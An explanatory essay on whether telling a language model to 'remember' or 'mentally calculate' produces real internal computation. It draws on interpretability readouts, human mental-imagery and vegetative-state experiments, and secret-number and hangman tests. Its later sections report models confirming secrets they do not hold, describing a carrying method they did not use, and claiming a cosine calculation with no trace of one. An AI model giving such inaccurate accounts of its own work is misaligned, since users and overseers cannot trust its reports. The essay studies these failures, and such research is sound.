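# Whether telling a language model to "remember" or "mentally calculate" shows internal computation

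## What the question is, and where silent work could happen in a language model

Language models are programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People sometimes tell a model to do something that should leave no trace in its text, such as remembering a word without mentioning it, or working out a sum mentally while writing about something else. Does anything inside the model correspond to the remembering or the calculating, and if so, did the instruction cause it? These are questions for interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained models.

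In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues told the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while focusing on evaluating 3² − 2. The model copied the sentence and wrote nothing about the arithmetic, so its text contains no answer to check. But partway through the word "crookedly", the researchers' tool for listing words from the model's internal state showed "nine" and then "seven", the values of 3² and 3² − 2.

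The model may have done the sum because it was told to, or simply because the sum was in the prompt. A language model does a lot of processing on any text in its prompt, with or without an instruction. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how language models work.

### What happens in one prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sonnet 4.5 splits "crookedly" into "cr", "ook" and "edly", and the recording with "nine" and "seven" comes from the token "ook". To choose the next token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, and one run through all of them is called a forward pass.

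At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector at a particular layer and position is called an activation. Gurnee and colleagues explain that at the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. At "ook", then, the vector after the last layer has to produce a high score for "edly". The vector in the middle layers doesn't have to encode the next token, so those layers could be computing something else.

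Each layer has two parts. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$u_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell},\dots,h_t^{\ell}), \qquad h_t^{\ell+1} = u_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(u_t^{\ell}).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention brings in information from other positions. Both add their outputs to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus all the outputs added up to that point, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes.

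Attention works with three vectors per position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In the description that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives, the key indicates what kind of information a position has on offer, and the value is the information itself. Where the query at the current position matches a key well, more of that position's value flows in. With $d$ for the length of these vectors:

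$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{fetched}_t = \sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i.$$

The sums stop at $t$, so a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. In ordinary use the software stores the keys and values of past tokens, which is how the model at "ook" can still get at something it computed at "3²" many tokens before. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications that use language models, rests its theory on the fact that attention is the only way for information to pass from one token position to another, because everything else acts on each position separately. (That holds for standard transformers, the design under discussion here. Some hybrid models have state-space layers, which also carry information across positions.)

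### Where a silent sum could go

One place where a model could do unwritten work is in the stack of layers at a single position. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the basic argument in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic requested. A model that answers (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass needs the intermediate value 7. The 7 is in neither the question nor the answer, so it should be somewhere in the residual stream, which is the bottleneck between layers. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in another Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, with the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, 21 reached the top of the list of readable words at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

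The model can also do the work at earlier tokens and retrieve the result at later ones. Nanda's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the token "Jordan", the model has already looked up both basketball and Chicago, before the text mentions sport. At "of", attention retrieves the information about basketball.

So the model may compute 3² − 2 at the tokens of the expression, before it has copied a word, and may merely retrieve the result at "ook". This is possible even though nine appears before seven at "ook", because attention at a given layer reads the earlier positions as they stood at that same layer. If the expression's tokens carry nine in the middle layers and seven in later ones, a position that retrieves from them layer by layer will show nine and seven in the same order. A recording at "ook" alone is therefore not enough to determine where the subtraction took place.

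The position of the instruction also matters, because the model's computation at each token cannot use later tokens. If the instruction comes after the sum, the model does the same computation at the sum's tokens as it would have done without the instruction.

Information at layer 40 of a language model can move up to layer 41 or across to a later token, but it can get back to layer 5 only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ceiling of a Task* that within one forward pass of a model with $L$ layers, information travels at most $L$ steps, however long the text.

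Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the limit for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. Their unit is one elementary operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and they bound the longest chain of such operations that can run without passing through a written token. For the largest Gemma 3 model the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, which comes to 11,662 at the maximum length. Going from a text of 1,024 tokens to one of 131,072 adds 140 to that total, a little over one percent. Copying a longer sentence therefore gives a model more positions at which to work in parallel, and next to nothing in the way of a longer chain of steps. (These are upper bounds. Training need not have produced anything that uses the depth.)

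Written reasoning avoids the limit because each written token starts another pass from the bottom layer. Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a fixed-depth transformer can, with $T$ written steps, solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Copying a sentence doesn't avoid the limit, because the prompt already determines every token of a faithful copy, so the tokens fed back in add no information about the sum. He and colleagues prove that with text of this sort (their examples are filler tokens and a restatement of the question), a model can still solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve.

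These limits matter for problems that need many steps in sequence, but they don't rule out computing 3² − 2 silently. The Opus 4.5 prompt needed three operations, and the model did them within its layers.

But they do affect what "holding in mind" can mean. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache name the near-absence of autonomous recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain. Because nothing keeps circulating while the model copies, if "seven" is present at "ook" and again at "wall", the model has computed it or fetched it at each of those positions. A different design could change this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that with recurrent layers, the length of the text adds directly to the available depth, and that feeding internal states back in as input, instead of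 tokens, could increase the depth much further.

### Four readings of one result

Suppose a model receives the painting prompt, copies the sentence, and gives some sign of having done the sum. At least four things might have happened.

The simplest explanation is verbal compliance, where the model says it did the silent task regardless of what happened inside it. If someone asks afterwards whether it worked out the sum, "yes" is the natural continuation of the conversation. If this is all that happens, there is no reason to expect "nine" or "seven" to be present inside the model while it copies.

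Priming means that a concept is active because the prompt contains its name or something related. If a prompt tells a model to think about citrus fruits, "orange" may become active just because the word "citrus" is there. For the sum 3² − 2, priming would favour number words and arithmetic words in no particular order. "Nine" is a borderline case, since "3²" and "nine" appear together so often that association alone might link them. "Seven" is harder to explain by priming because it depends on both the square and the subtraction, though the sum is small enough that the model might have memorised "3² − 2 = 7" whole. A sum with less familiar numbers would be a cleaner test.

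In triggered computation, the model works out the result because the problem is in the prompt, whether or not it is told to. The Michael Jordan lookup is an example. In this case, "nine" and "seven" come from actual arithmetic, but they would appear just the same if the prompt only mentioned that somebody had scribbled 3² − 2 on the back of the painting.

People usually want to claim instructed computation, which means that the model works out or holds the result because the prompt tells it to. The most important part of this claim is that the model would not have done so without the instruction, and no single recording can check that.

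| Reading | "Nine" and "seven" during copying | The sum in the prompt, no instruction | A later request for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal compliance | No reason to expect either | No reason to expect either | "7", from a fresh calculation |
| Priming | Number words, perhaps "nine"; no special reason for "seven" or for an order | The same words, about as often | "7", from a fresh calculation |
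| Triggered computation | "Nine", then "seven" | "Nine", then "seven", about as often | "7", fresh or from the earlier result |
| Instructed computation | "Nine", then "seven" | Neither, or far less often | "7", fresh or from the earlier result |

The right-hand column doesn't help distinguish between the readings. They all predict a correct answer afterwards, because the arithmetic problem is still in the context when the request arrives and one forward pass is enough to solve it. To make the later answer informative, an experimenter would have to cut off access to the problem, use one too long for a single pass, or alter the result during the copying and see whether the answer changes.

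The column with the sum but no instruction separates triggered from instructed computation. Gurnee and colleagues included prompts that merely mention the target, and these had almost as large an effect as the explicit instruction, which is the main reason for caution about the painting example.

Mixtures are possible, and I think likely enough to deserve a place in the scheme.

The model might do the arithmetic at the sum's tokens without being told to, and the instruction might make it keep the result while it copies. The definition above counts this as instructed computation, even though the instruction would explain only why the model kept the result, not why it did the arithmetic.

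### Following a prompt is also computing

The objection that the model is only responding to its prompt in these cases would apply to any result, because the model's weights stay fixed while it runs and, apart from some randomness in the choice of tokens, only the prompt varies. A model that squares 3 and subtracts 2 is responding to its prompt, and so is one that merely writes "done", but they do different processing between reading the prompt and producing the output. Following a prompt therefore doesn't rule out real computation, and the useful question is which computation the instruction causes.

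That question calls for a comparison. Write $p(S,I)$ for the share of trials in which "seven" appears during copying when the prompt contains both the sum and the instruction, $p(S,0)$ for the share with the sum alone, and $p(0,0)$ for the share with neither. Then

$$p(S,I) - p(0,0) = \big[p(S,I) - p(S,0)\big] + \big[p(S,0) - p(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the instruction. The second is the effect of including the sum in the prompt, which combines priming and triggered computation. An experiment that compares the full prompt only with one that lacks both the instruction and the sum measures the total effect and can't separate the two brackets.

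Even a large first bracket would not show how the instruction works. Nanda writes that he was surprised such instructions work at all, and that he has no good hypothesis about the mechanism.

### Reading an activation and changing it

A readout shows what an activation contains without changing anything in the model. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which produced "nine" and "seven", is a readout that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, on average over many contexts. But a readout can detect a quantity that has no effect on what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, compares this to a scoreboard, which follows the game but doesn't influence it.

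In an intervention, researchers alter the activation during the forward pass and see what changes as a result. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They replaced the soccer component with an equally strong rugby component and left the rest alone. The model then answered "Rugby", so the component influenced the answer rather than just recording it.

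Interventions show that a model uses a representation, but they don't by themselves show that an instruction caused the model to form it. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" internally before answering "8". Swapping in "ant" changes the answer to "6", so the spider representation affects the answer. But the prompt contains no instruction to hold a spider in mind, so this is triggered computation, and a successful swap on the painting prompt could reflect the same thing.

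The painting prompt is also hard to test by intervention. The test would replace "nine" with "eight" in the middle layers and look for "six" where "seven" had been. The model writes the same copied sentence either way, so the effect could appear only in a further readout or in a later answer, and the model can calculate the later answer afresh from the prompt. Number words are also poorly suited to swaps. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one number word for another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match, none of 48 swaps at normal strength succeeded, compared with 42 of 48 for countries. They suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the part of the activation that the J-lens picks out, or that its working representation of them may not line up with the J-lens directions for number words.

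## How the same inference was tested in people told to imagine something

Psychologists and neurologists faced this problem long before language models existed. An onlooker can't check whether someone is picturing a map or playing tennis in their head, and the person's own report afterwards proves little. So researchers looked for signs of imagining in response times or in blood flow to parts of the brain, then argued for years about what had caused them.

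### Scanning a map from memory

Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images preserve distance, so moving attention further across an image takes longer. *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball, 1978) tested this with a map of a fictional island. Eleven students memorised seven locations on the map until they could redraw each one to within 0.64 cm. The seven locations make 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. On each trial, the student pictured the map, focused on a named location and then heard a second word. If that word named something on the map, the student imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. Average response times rose linearly with distance, with a correlation of .97.

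An earlier experiment in the same paper makes it unlikely that the students were stepping through a mental list, in which distant objects are simply more entries apart. People pictured three letters on a line, and the researchers varied the distance to the target letter separately from the number of letters in between. Each added time on its own. A plain list would not explain the effect of distance, because there is no reason for such a list to include distances.

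Kosslyn and colleagues had another eleven students learn the same map, focus on the first object and hear the same words. They asked these students only to decide as fast as they could whether the second object was on the map, and never mentioned scanning. The change in instructions made the answers faster and reduced the correlation between distance and time to .09.

Zenon Pylyshyn, the main critic of this work, offered an explanation that the control group doesn't rule out. As Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984) summarise it in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, the instructions leave open whether people should move their attention across an image or imagine a physical event happening in real time. Everyone knows that a speck takes longer to fly further. People who took the instructions the second way would wait for about as long as the flight should take and then press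 the button, which they could do without forming an image. Pylyshyn called the knowledge they would be using tacit. On his account, the instruction does cause a computation, but not the one it describes. His evidence was that scanning effects change with the instructions and the exact form of the task, in ways that people's beliefs and goals explain.

A cruder worry is that participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and supply it. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the hypothesis demand characteristics. In the letter experiment by Kosslyn and colleagues, two of the twelve participants had noticed a distance effect in their own performance. The researchers chose the map partly because it would be hard to fake response times proportional to 21 distances. When they explained the hypothesis afterwards, nobody reported having suspected it. Such interviews are weak evidence, though.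 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* points out that a vague hunch can influence people even if they can't state it, and that people may play down what they guessed if they sense that the experimenter wants them not to have guessed.

The same article describes a 1983 study in which Margaret Intons-Peterson had assistants run imagery experiments from identical written scripts. She led some assistants to expect better performance with imagined material and others to expect it with visible material. Participants did better in whichever condition their assistant expected because, as videotapes eventually showed, the assistants read the instructions for that condition more slowly and clearly. Jolicoeur and Kosslyn replied in 1985 that response times in her data still rose linearly with distance, whatever the assistants expected.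 Expectation therefore shifted the scores but didn't create the linear rise, which was the effect Kosslyn cared about.

Pinker and colleagues left out the instruction and told 45 students only that the experiment was about visual memory. Each student saw a few dots and then, after a delay of zero, two or ten seconds depending on the group, an arrow, and had to judge whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. For distances of 1.5 to 12 cm between the arrow and the dot, response times rose by about 19 milliseconds per centimetre. At zero distance, response times went up instead of down, which the researchers attributed to small errors in where people remembered the dots. People who only heard a description of the task couldn't predict this pattern, which makes it hard to believe that participants produced it from what they knew.

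Kosslyn's control group also had no instruction to scan, but showed no distance effect. The difference between the tasks may explain this. People could use a memorised list to answer whether the island had a well, but the task with the arrow and the vanished dot required them to work out where things had been. People apparently scan when the task needs it, whether or not they are told to, which is triggered computation in the terms used for the painting prompt.

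The best evidence that scanning is real comes from people whom nobody told to scan, which is slightly awkward for Kosslyn, because people who are told to scan might be doing something else. *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms*, a later study of the two kinds of task, concluded that they involve different processes. However, Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that rates of scanning across an imagined pattern correlated highly with rates for a visible one, so anyone inventing the times would need a good idea of how fast real scanning is. The dispute was never resolved. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) was still distinguishing what the mind's architecture produces from what people simulate using their knowledge.

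### A patient told to play tennis

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury. She was awake at times but showed no outward sign of awareness. They put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, and told her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home for thirty seconds at a time. The tennis instruction produced activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. The house instruction produced activity in regions that people use to find their way around. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns, and Owen and colleagues concluded that the patient was conscious and had decided to cooperate.

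Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, noticed that the last word of each command referred to what the patient was supposed to imagine. He suggested that the word "tennis" alone might have activated the motor regions, without any decision or awareness. To check this, he proposed using a sentence that contained the word but no instruction, "Sharleen was playing tennis", and a command that ended on tennis but asked for the house, "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis". A patient who understood the command should show the house pattern rather than the tennis pattern expected from a reaction to the last word.

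Nachev and Husain (2007), in a comment with the same title, objected to the form of the inference. If imagining tennis produces a certain activity, it doesn't follow that the activity means someone is imagining tennis. In odds form:

$$\frac{P(\text{imagining}\mid\text{activity})}{P(\text{not imagining}\mid\text{activity})}=\frac{P(\text{activity}\mid\text{imagining})}{P(\text{activity}\mid\text{not imagining})}\times\frac{P(\text{imagining})}{P(\text{not imagining})}$$

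Data from the healthy volunteers gave an estimate for the numerator of the middle fraction. The dispute was about the denominator, because other experiments had shown that hearing or seeing something associated with an action can activate the brain areas for that action, even without awareness. Nachev and Husain added that the comparison condition, an instruction to relax, did not mention tennis. They would have compared "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis".

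They also saw no evidence that the patient had decided to cooperate. If the scan had shown no response, they wrote, Owen's group would have called the patient unaware, not uncooperative, so no result would have counted as a refusal.

Owen and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science*. They argued that a word produces a brief response, whereas the patient's activity lasted the full thirty seconds, until the cue to rest. They also reported that healthy listeners showed no sustained activity in these regions when they heard sentences with the same key words but no instruction, such as one about a man who enjoyed playing tennis.

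Nachev and Husain had already argued that duration could not settle the question, because the blood response is slow and outlasts the neural activity behind it. That is a good reason to ignore differences of a few seconds, but a weaker reason to ignore a difference of thirty. The control sentences have a different weakness because they were played to healthy people. A healthy listener can ignore a sentence about someone else playing tennis, but a badly injured brain may not respond to the bare word in the same way.

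Another experiment avoided most of this problem. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti, Audrey Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues scanned 54 patients and found five who could change their brain activity on command. They then asked one of those five patients six simple yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father had a particular name. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and the rooms of a house for the other. The cue to respond was always the neutral word "answer", whichever reply was correct. His brain activity matched the right answer for five questions, and the scan showed no usable activity in the relevant regions for the sixth. The probability of getting five out of five right by flipping a coin is 1 in 32.

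The patient had heard both options, and which one he imagined depended on a fact about his family that wasn't in the question, so the word "tennis" can't explain the result here. He had to understand the question, remember the fact, apply an arbitrary rule and keep up the right kind of imagery. This also largely answers the complaint about choice, since different questions led to different imagery under the same cue.

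A negative scan is much weaker evidence than a positive one. In *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following in Traumatic Disorders*, the tennis task was positive in nine of ten healthy people, but in none of the three patients who could follow commands at the bedside. It was positive in two of the seven patients who showed no such behaviour. Doctors now say that patients with this kind of positive result have cognitive motor dissociation. According to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, researchers have also found it with EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, and in intensive care soon after the injury.

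### Told not to think of a white bear

"Do not imagine playing tennis" keeps nearly all the words of the original instruction and reverses the request, but it is a good control only if people can obey it. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to speak their thoughts into a tape recorder for two five-minute periods. The students were told to try to think of a white bear in one period and to try not to in the other. In both periods, they rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind. Half the students did the suppression period first.

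During suppression, the students still reported the bear an average of 6.78 times per period, or more than once a minute, counting both bell rings and spoken mentions. During expression, they reported it 19.22 times. The instruction to suppress the thought therefore had a large effect but failed to keep the thought out. Reports also rebounded after suppression, to about 22 when students were then free to express the thought, compared with about 16 for students who expressed it from the start.

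Wegner and colleagues attribute both results to the kind of cue that suppression provides. "Not a white bear" gives people nothing else to think about. They turn to something nearby, such as the light switch, lose interest, and try to recall the task, which makes them think of the bear. They also come to associate everything in the room with the bear, so their surroundings later remind them of it. If this is right, a single fixed distraction should reduce the rebound. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. This group reported the bear 21 times in the later expression period, compared with 34 for people who had suppressed it without the car and about 15 for those who had expressed it first. The Volkswagen didn't reliably reduce intrusions during suppression.

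The experiment has a gap for present purposes. It had no group that merely heard a white bear mentioned, so it can't say how many of the intrusions came from the mention and how many from the effort to suppress. The measure is self-report too, and a bell to ring is itself a reminder. (In a follow-up, the researchers dropped either the bell or the talking and found the same pattern of correlations, but they couldn't compare the averages across the groups.)

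Even so, it gives a reason to doubt that a concept being active after an instruction to think about it shows obedience by itself, because the concept can also be active after an instruction not to think about it. The gap between 19.22 and 6.78 is more informative, since both instructions name the bear. Researchers have since given language models the same pair of instructions.

### Which tests carry over to a language model

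These disputes produced a test that can be applied to language models almost unchanged, which is to present the same words without the instruction. It works better on a model than on a person because a researcher can run the same model thousands of times on two prompts that differ only in the instruction, with no memory of one trial affecting the next and no research assistant reading one prompt more slowly. But as in the arrow task, a model may do the work without being told to. The control sentence also has to match closely. "Sharleen was playing tennis" differs from "Imagine playing tennis" in grammar and subject as well as in lacking a command.

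Activity that persists over time is much weaker evidence in a language model than it was in Owen's patient. She heard the word "tennis" for less than a second, so if the activity continued twenty seconds later, her brain was either sustaining something or bringing it back from memory. A language model can attend to the instruction again at every later position, so a concept that shows up at each word of a copied sentence may come from a separate lookup each time. The nearest human equivalent would be a patient who heard the command on a loop throughout the scan.

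The same holds for a concept that the prompt only mentions, since the model can read those tokens just as easily. Persistence is therefore evidence about the instruction only when the concept lasts longer, or appears more strongly, with the instruction than with the mention. An experimenter could also block attention to the instruction partway through the copying and check whether the concept persists. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because later tokens may already contain information copied from the instruction.

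Monti's test is the one language-model experiments could most usefully borrow. A model asked for the result of a silent sum may calculate it only when asked, whereas people in Monti's design had to use imagery to give an answer that the instruction's wording did not determine. A prompt could similarly tell a model to copy a sentence while thinking of citrus fruit if a certain river flows through France, and of snow if it doesn't. Both concepts are in the prompt, so priming gives no reason to favour the correct one, particularly if the experimenter swaps the rule on half the trials. Only the instruction links French rivers to citrus fruit. If a readout during the copying reliably showed the correct concept, the model must have worked out the answer and applied the rule.

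## What models say they remembered or calculated

When asked whether it did a silent task, a model is likely to give a convincing answer whether or not it did, because it was trained on text in which people often describe what they remembered or how they worked something out. To test how reliable such answers are, some researchers have told models to keep a secret and looked for contradictions. Others have compared models' descriptions of their own processing with evidence from inside the models.

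### Thinking of an object or a number

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object never settles on one. It writes each answer to fit the earlier ones, and many objects may still fit at any point. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the idea into a classroom exercise, compares this to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise" version of the game, where the object emerges from the questions.

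Shanahan and colleagues also described a way to check whether the model chose its object at the start of the game. The player gives up, asks the model to reveal the object, and then regenerates the reply. If the model names a different object the second time, and both objects fit all the earlier answers, it hadn't chosen one at the start.

This check works because, apart from small numerical differences, randomness enters only when the software picks a token. The text before the reveal is the same both times, so the model's internal state is too. If that state already represented one chosen object, that object's name should score far above the others. Getting the same name twice is weaker evidence, because the earlier answers may have left only one obvious candidate.

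Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with numbers. They told a model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it, used a fixed reply in the model's turn to confirm that it had done so, and then asked whether the number was, say, 4. They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations, and tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025.

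Suppose a model settles on a number $x$ before the question arrives and then answers honestly. It says yes to $i$ only when $x = i$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes}\mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x=i) = 1.$$

The model may prefer some numbers to others, but the sum should still be one.

For seven of the 17 models the sum was zero, because they answered "no" to every number from 1 to 10 in all 2,000 conversations. Another four had sums below 0.05. Huang and colleagues suggest that "no" is the likelier continuation for these models because any particular guess is probably wrong. The denials may be literally true, since a model with no number in mind isn't thinking of 4 or any other number. If so, the model was wrong earlier when it confirmed that it had a number in mind.

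The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, did much better. This is how many times it said yes in the 200 conversations about each number:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it said yes | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

That makes 217 in all, and dividing by 200 gives a sum of 1.085. With 200 conversations per number, the standard error of the sum is about 0.06, so the result is compatible with one and the model passes. But it passes only for some ranges. When the range was 1 to 3, the sum was 2.18, so the model answered yes to each number about 73 percent of the time on average. For 1 to 20 the sum was 0.08. For 1 to 2 it was zero, so the model never answered yes to either number.

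Even the ten-number result is evidence against a stored number. All 2,000 conversations are identical up to the question, so the model's state at that point is the same in all of them, and any number stored by then would be too. The model should then say yes to that number nearly always and to the others nearly never. Instead, it said yes to 7 in about 60 percent of conversations and to 6 in 20 percent, so the answer still depended on chance when the model gave it.

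A perfect sum wouldn't prove much either. A model could reach exactly one by always saying yes to 7 and no to everything else, which requires only a habit of favouring seven. (People asked for a number show the same preference.)

Several of the 17 models write out reasoning before they answer, but this didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 had a sum of 0.64 and QwQ-32B had a sum of 0.005. The design may explain this, because the confirmation was a fixed text and these models couldn't write down a number before the question came.

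Huang and colleagues also had two versions of GPT-4o play a longer game, with up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others by size, weight, hardness and other properties. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5 percent of its games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but I doubt that this is the full explanation. In their control experiment, they named the object for GPT-4o at every step and supplied the correct rankings, and it still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from poor comparisons over a long conversation, so the number game is the better test of whether anything is stored at all.

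### Hangman, with and without private notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model can keep a secret word when it has somewhere to write it. The model chose a word for hangman, and a scripted player guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, which was either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that also fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and denied the other four. Answering yes or no at random would pass one time in 32.

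In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and the scripted player asked about symptoms. Four open-weight models played each game 50 times under each condition. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four.

| What the model could see from earlier turns | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The public conversation and all its hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
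| The public conversation and a short private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The 16 and 18 percent figures are both for Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model that tended to reveal the illness in this game, which counted as a failure. Without notes, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied every candidate, including the word it had revealed in the other branch. The larger GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in the same hangman game.

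All four models can write hidden reasoning before they reply, so a model may well write "planet" there on the first turn. But standard chat software deletes this reasoning between turns, so the model can't attend to it on later turns. Baldelli and colleagues documented the resulting failure in the chat interfaces for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from the conversation, scored only between 0 and 14 percent at hangman because the secret had never been part of it.

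When the software keeps the reasoning or the note, the secret word is ordinary text hidden only from the user. The model picks the word by chance as it writes, and the text preserves that choice for every later turn. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a hidden monologue would remove the difficulty. With the word written down, the model can truthfully say that it has one in mind, in roughly the sense that someone with the word on a slip of paper can, but the task is no longer silent.

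Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without such notes can't play properly. Suppose that "planet" and "basket" both fit the public conversation and the player guesses the letter P. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same either way, so it can't be right for both words.

The proof assumes that the secret could be either word while the conversation stays the same. It doesn't apply to a model that always chooses "planet" after the same opening, because that model could derive the word again from the text on every turn and still answer consistently. So the proof rules out only a free choice that the model stores nowhere. The low scores show that these models didn't reliably derive a fixed secret from the text either.

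The painting prompt demands less than these games do. The sum 3² − 2 has only one answer, and a prompt that says to think about citrus fruit names the thing to think about. The model doesn't have to make a choice and preserve it, because it can get the content from the prompt again at any token. Failure at hangman is therefore no reason to think that a model can't keep a named concept active while it copies a sentence. It is a reason to give very little weight to "I've thought of one". (A choice can exist shortly before the model writes it, as with the "Soccer" that Gurnee and colleagues found inside Sonnet 4.5, but it would have to last much longer to survive a game of questions.)

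### How a model says it added 36 and 59

Asking a model how it did a sum is a different kind of test, because some process certainly produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps.

The model uses parallel paths. One estimates the result at around 92. Another calculates the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the correct answer.

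When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The arithmetic is correct, so checking it wouldn't reveal that the explanation doesn't match the paths the researchers found.

According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add without any such guide. Training produced a method of adding that few people would think to describe. When asked to explain its answer, the model describes the textbook method instead.

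Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short, simple prompts, so the model could be doing some form of carrying that the method misses. The last-digit path does affect answers, however. In another prompt, where the model had to add numbers to predict a year, the researchers replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

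In the same work, the researchers also asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily work out. The model sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it. The researchers found no evidence of any such calculation, though their method is too limited to rule one out. In the addition case, the model also described a calculation that the researchers couldn't find, but it had done a different one that worked. Someone who read only the conversations couldn't tell these cases apart.

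### What would make a report introspective

A self-report can also be correct by luck, or because the model learned a true sentence about itself in training. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, therefore define a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped to cause the report.

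Comșa and Shanahan's example of a failure comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they asked to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. A few of the other steps might loosely correspond to something inside the model. But they think imitation of human writers is by far the most likely source of the whole list, so the list does not meet the causal part of the condition.

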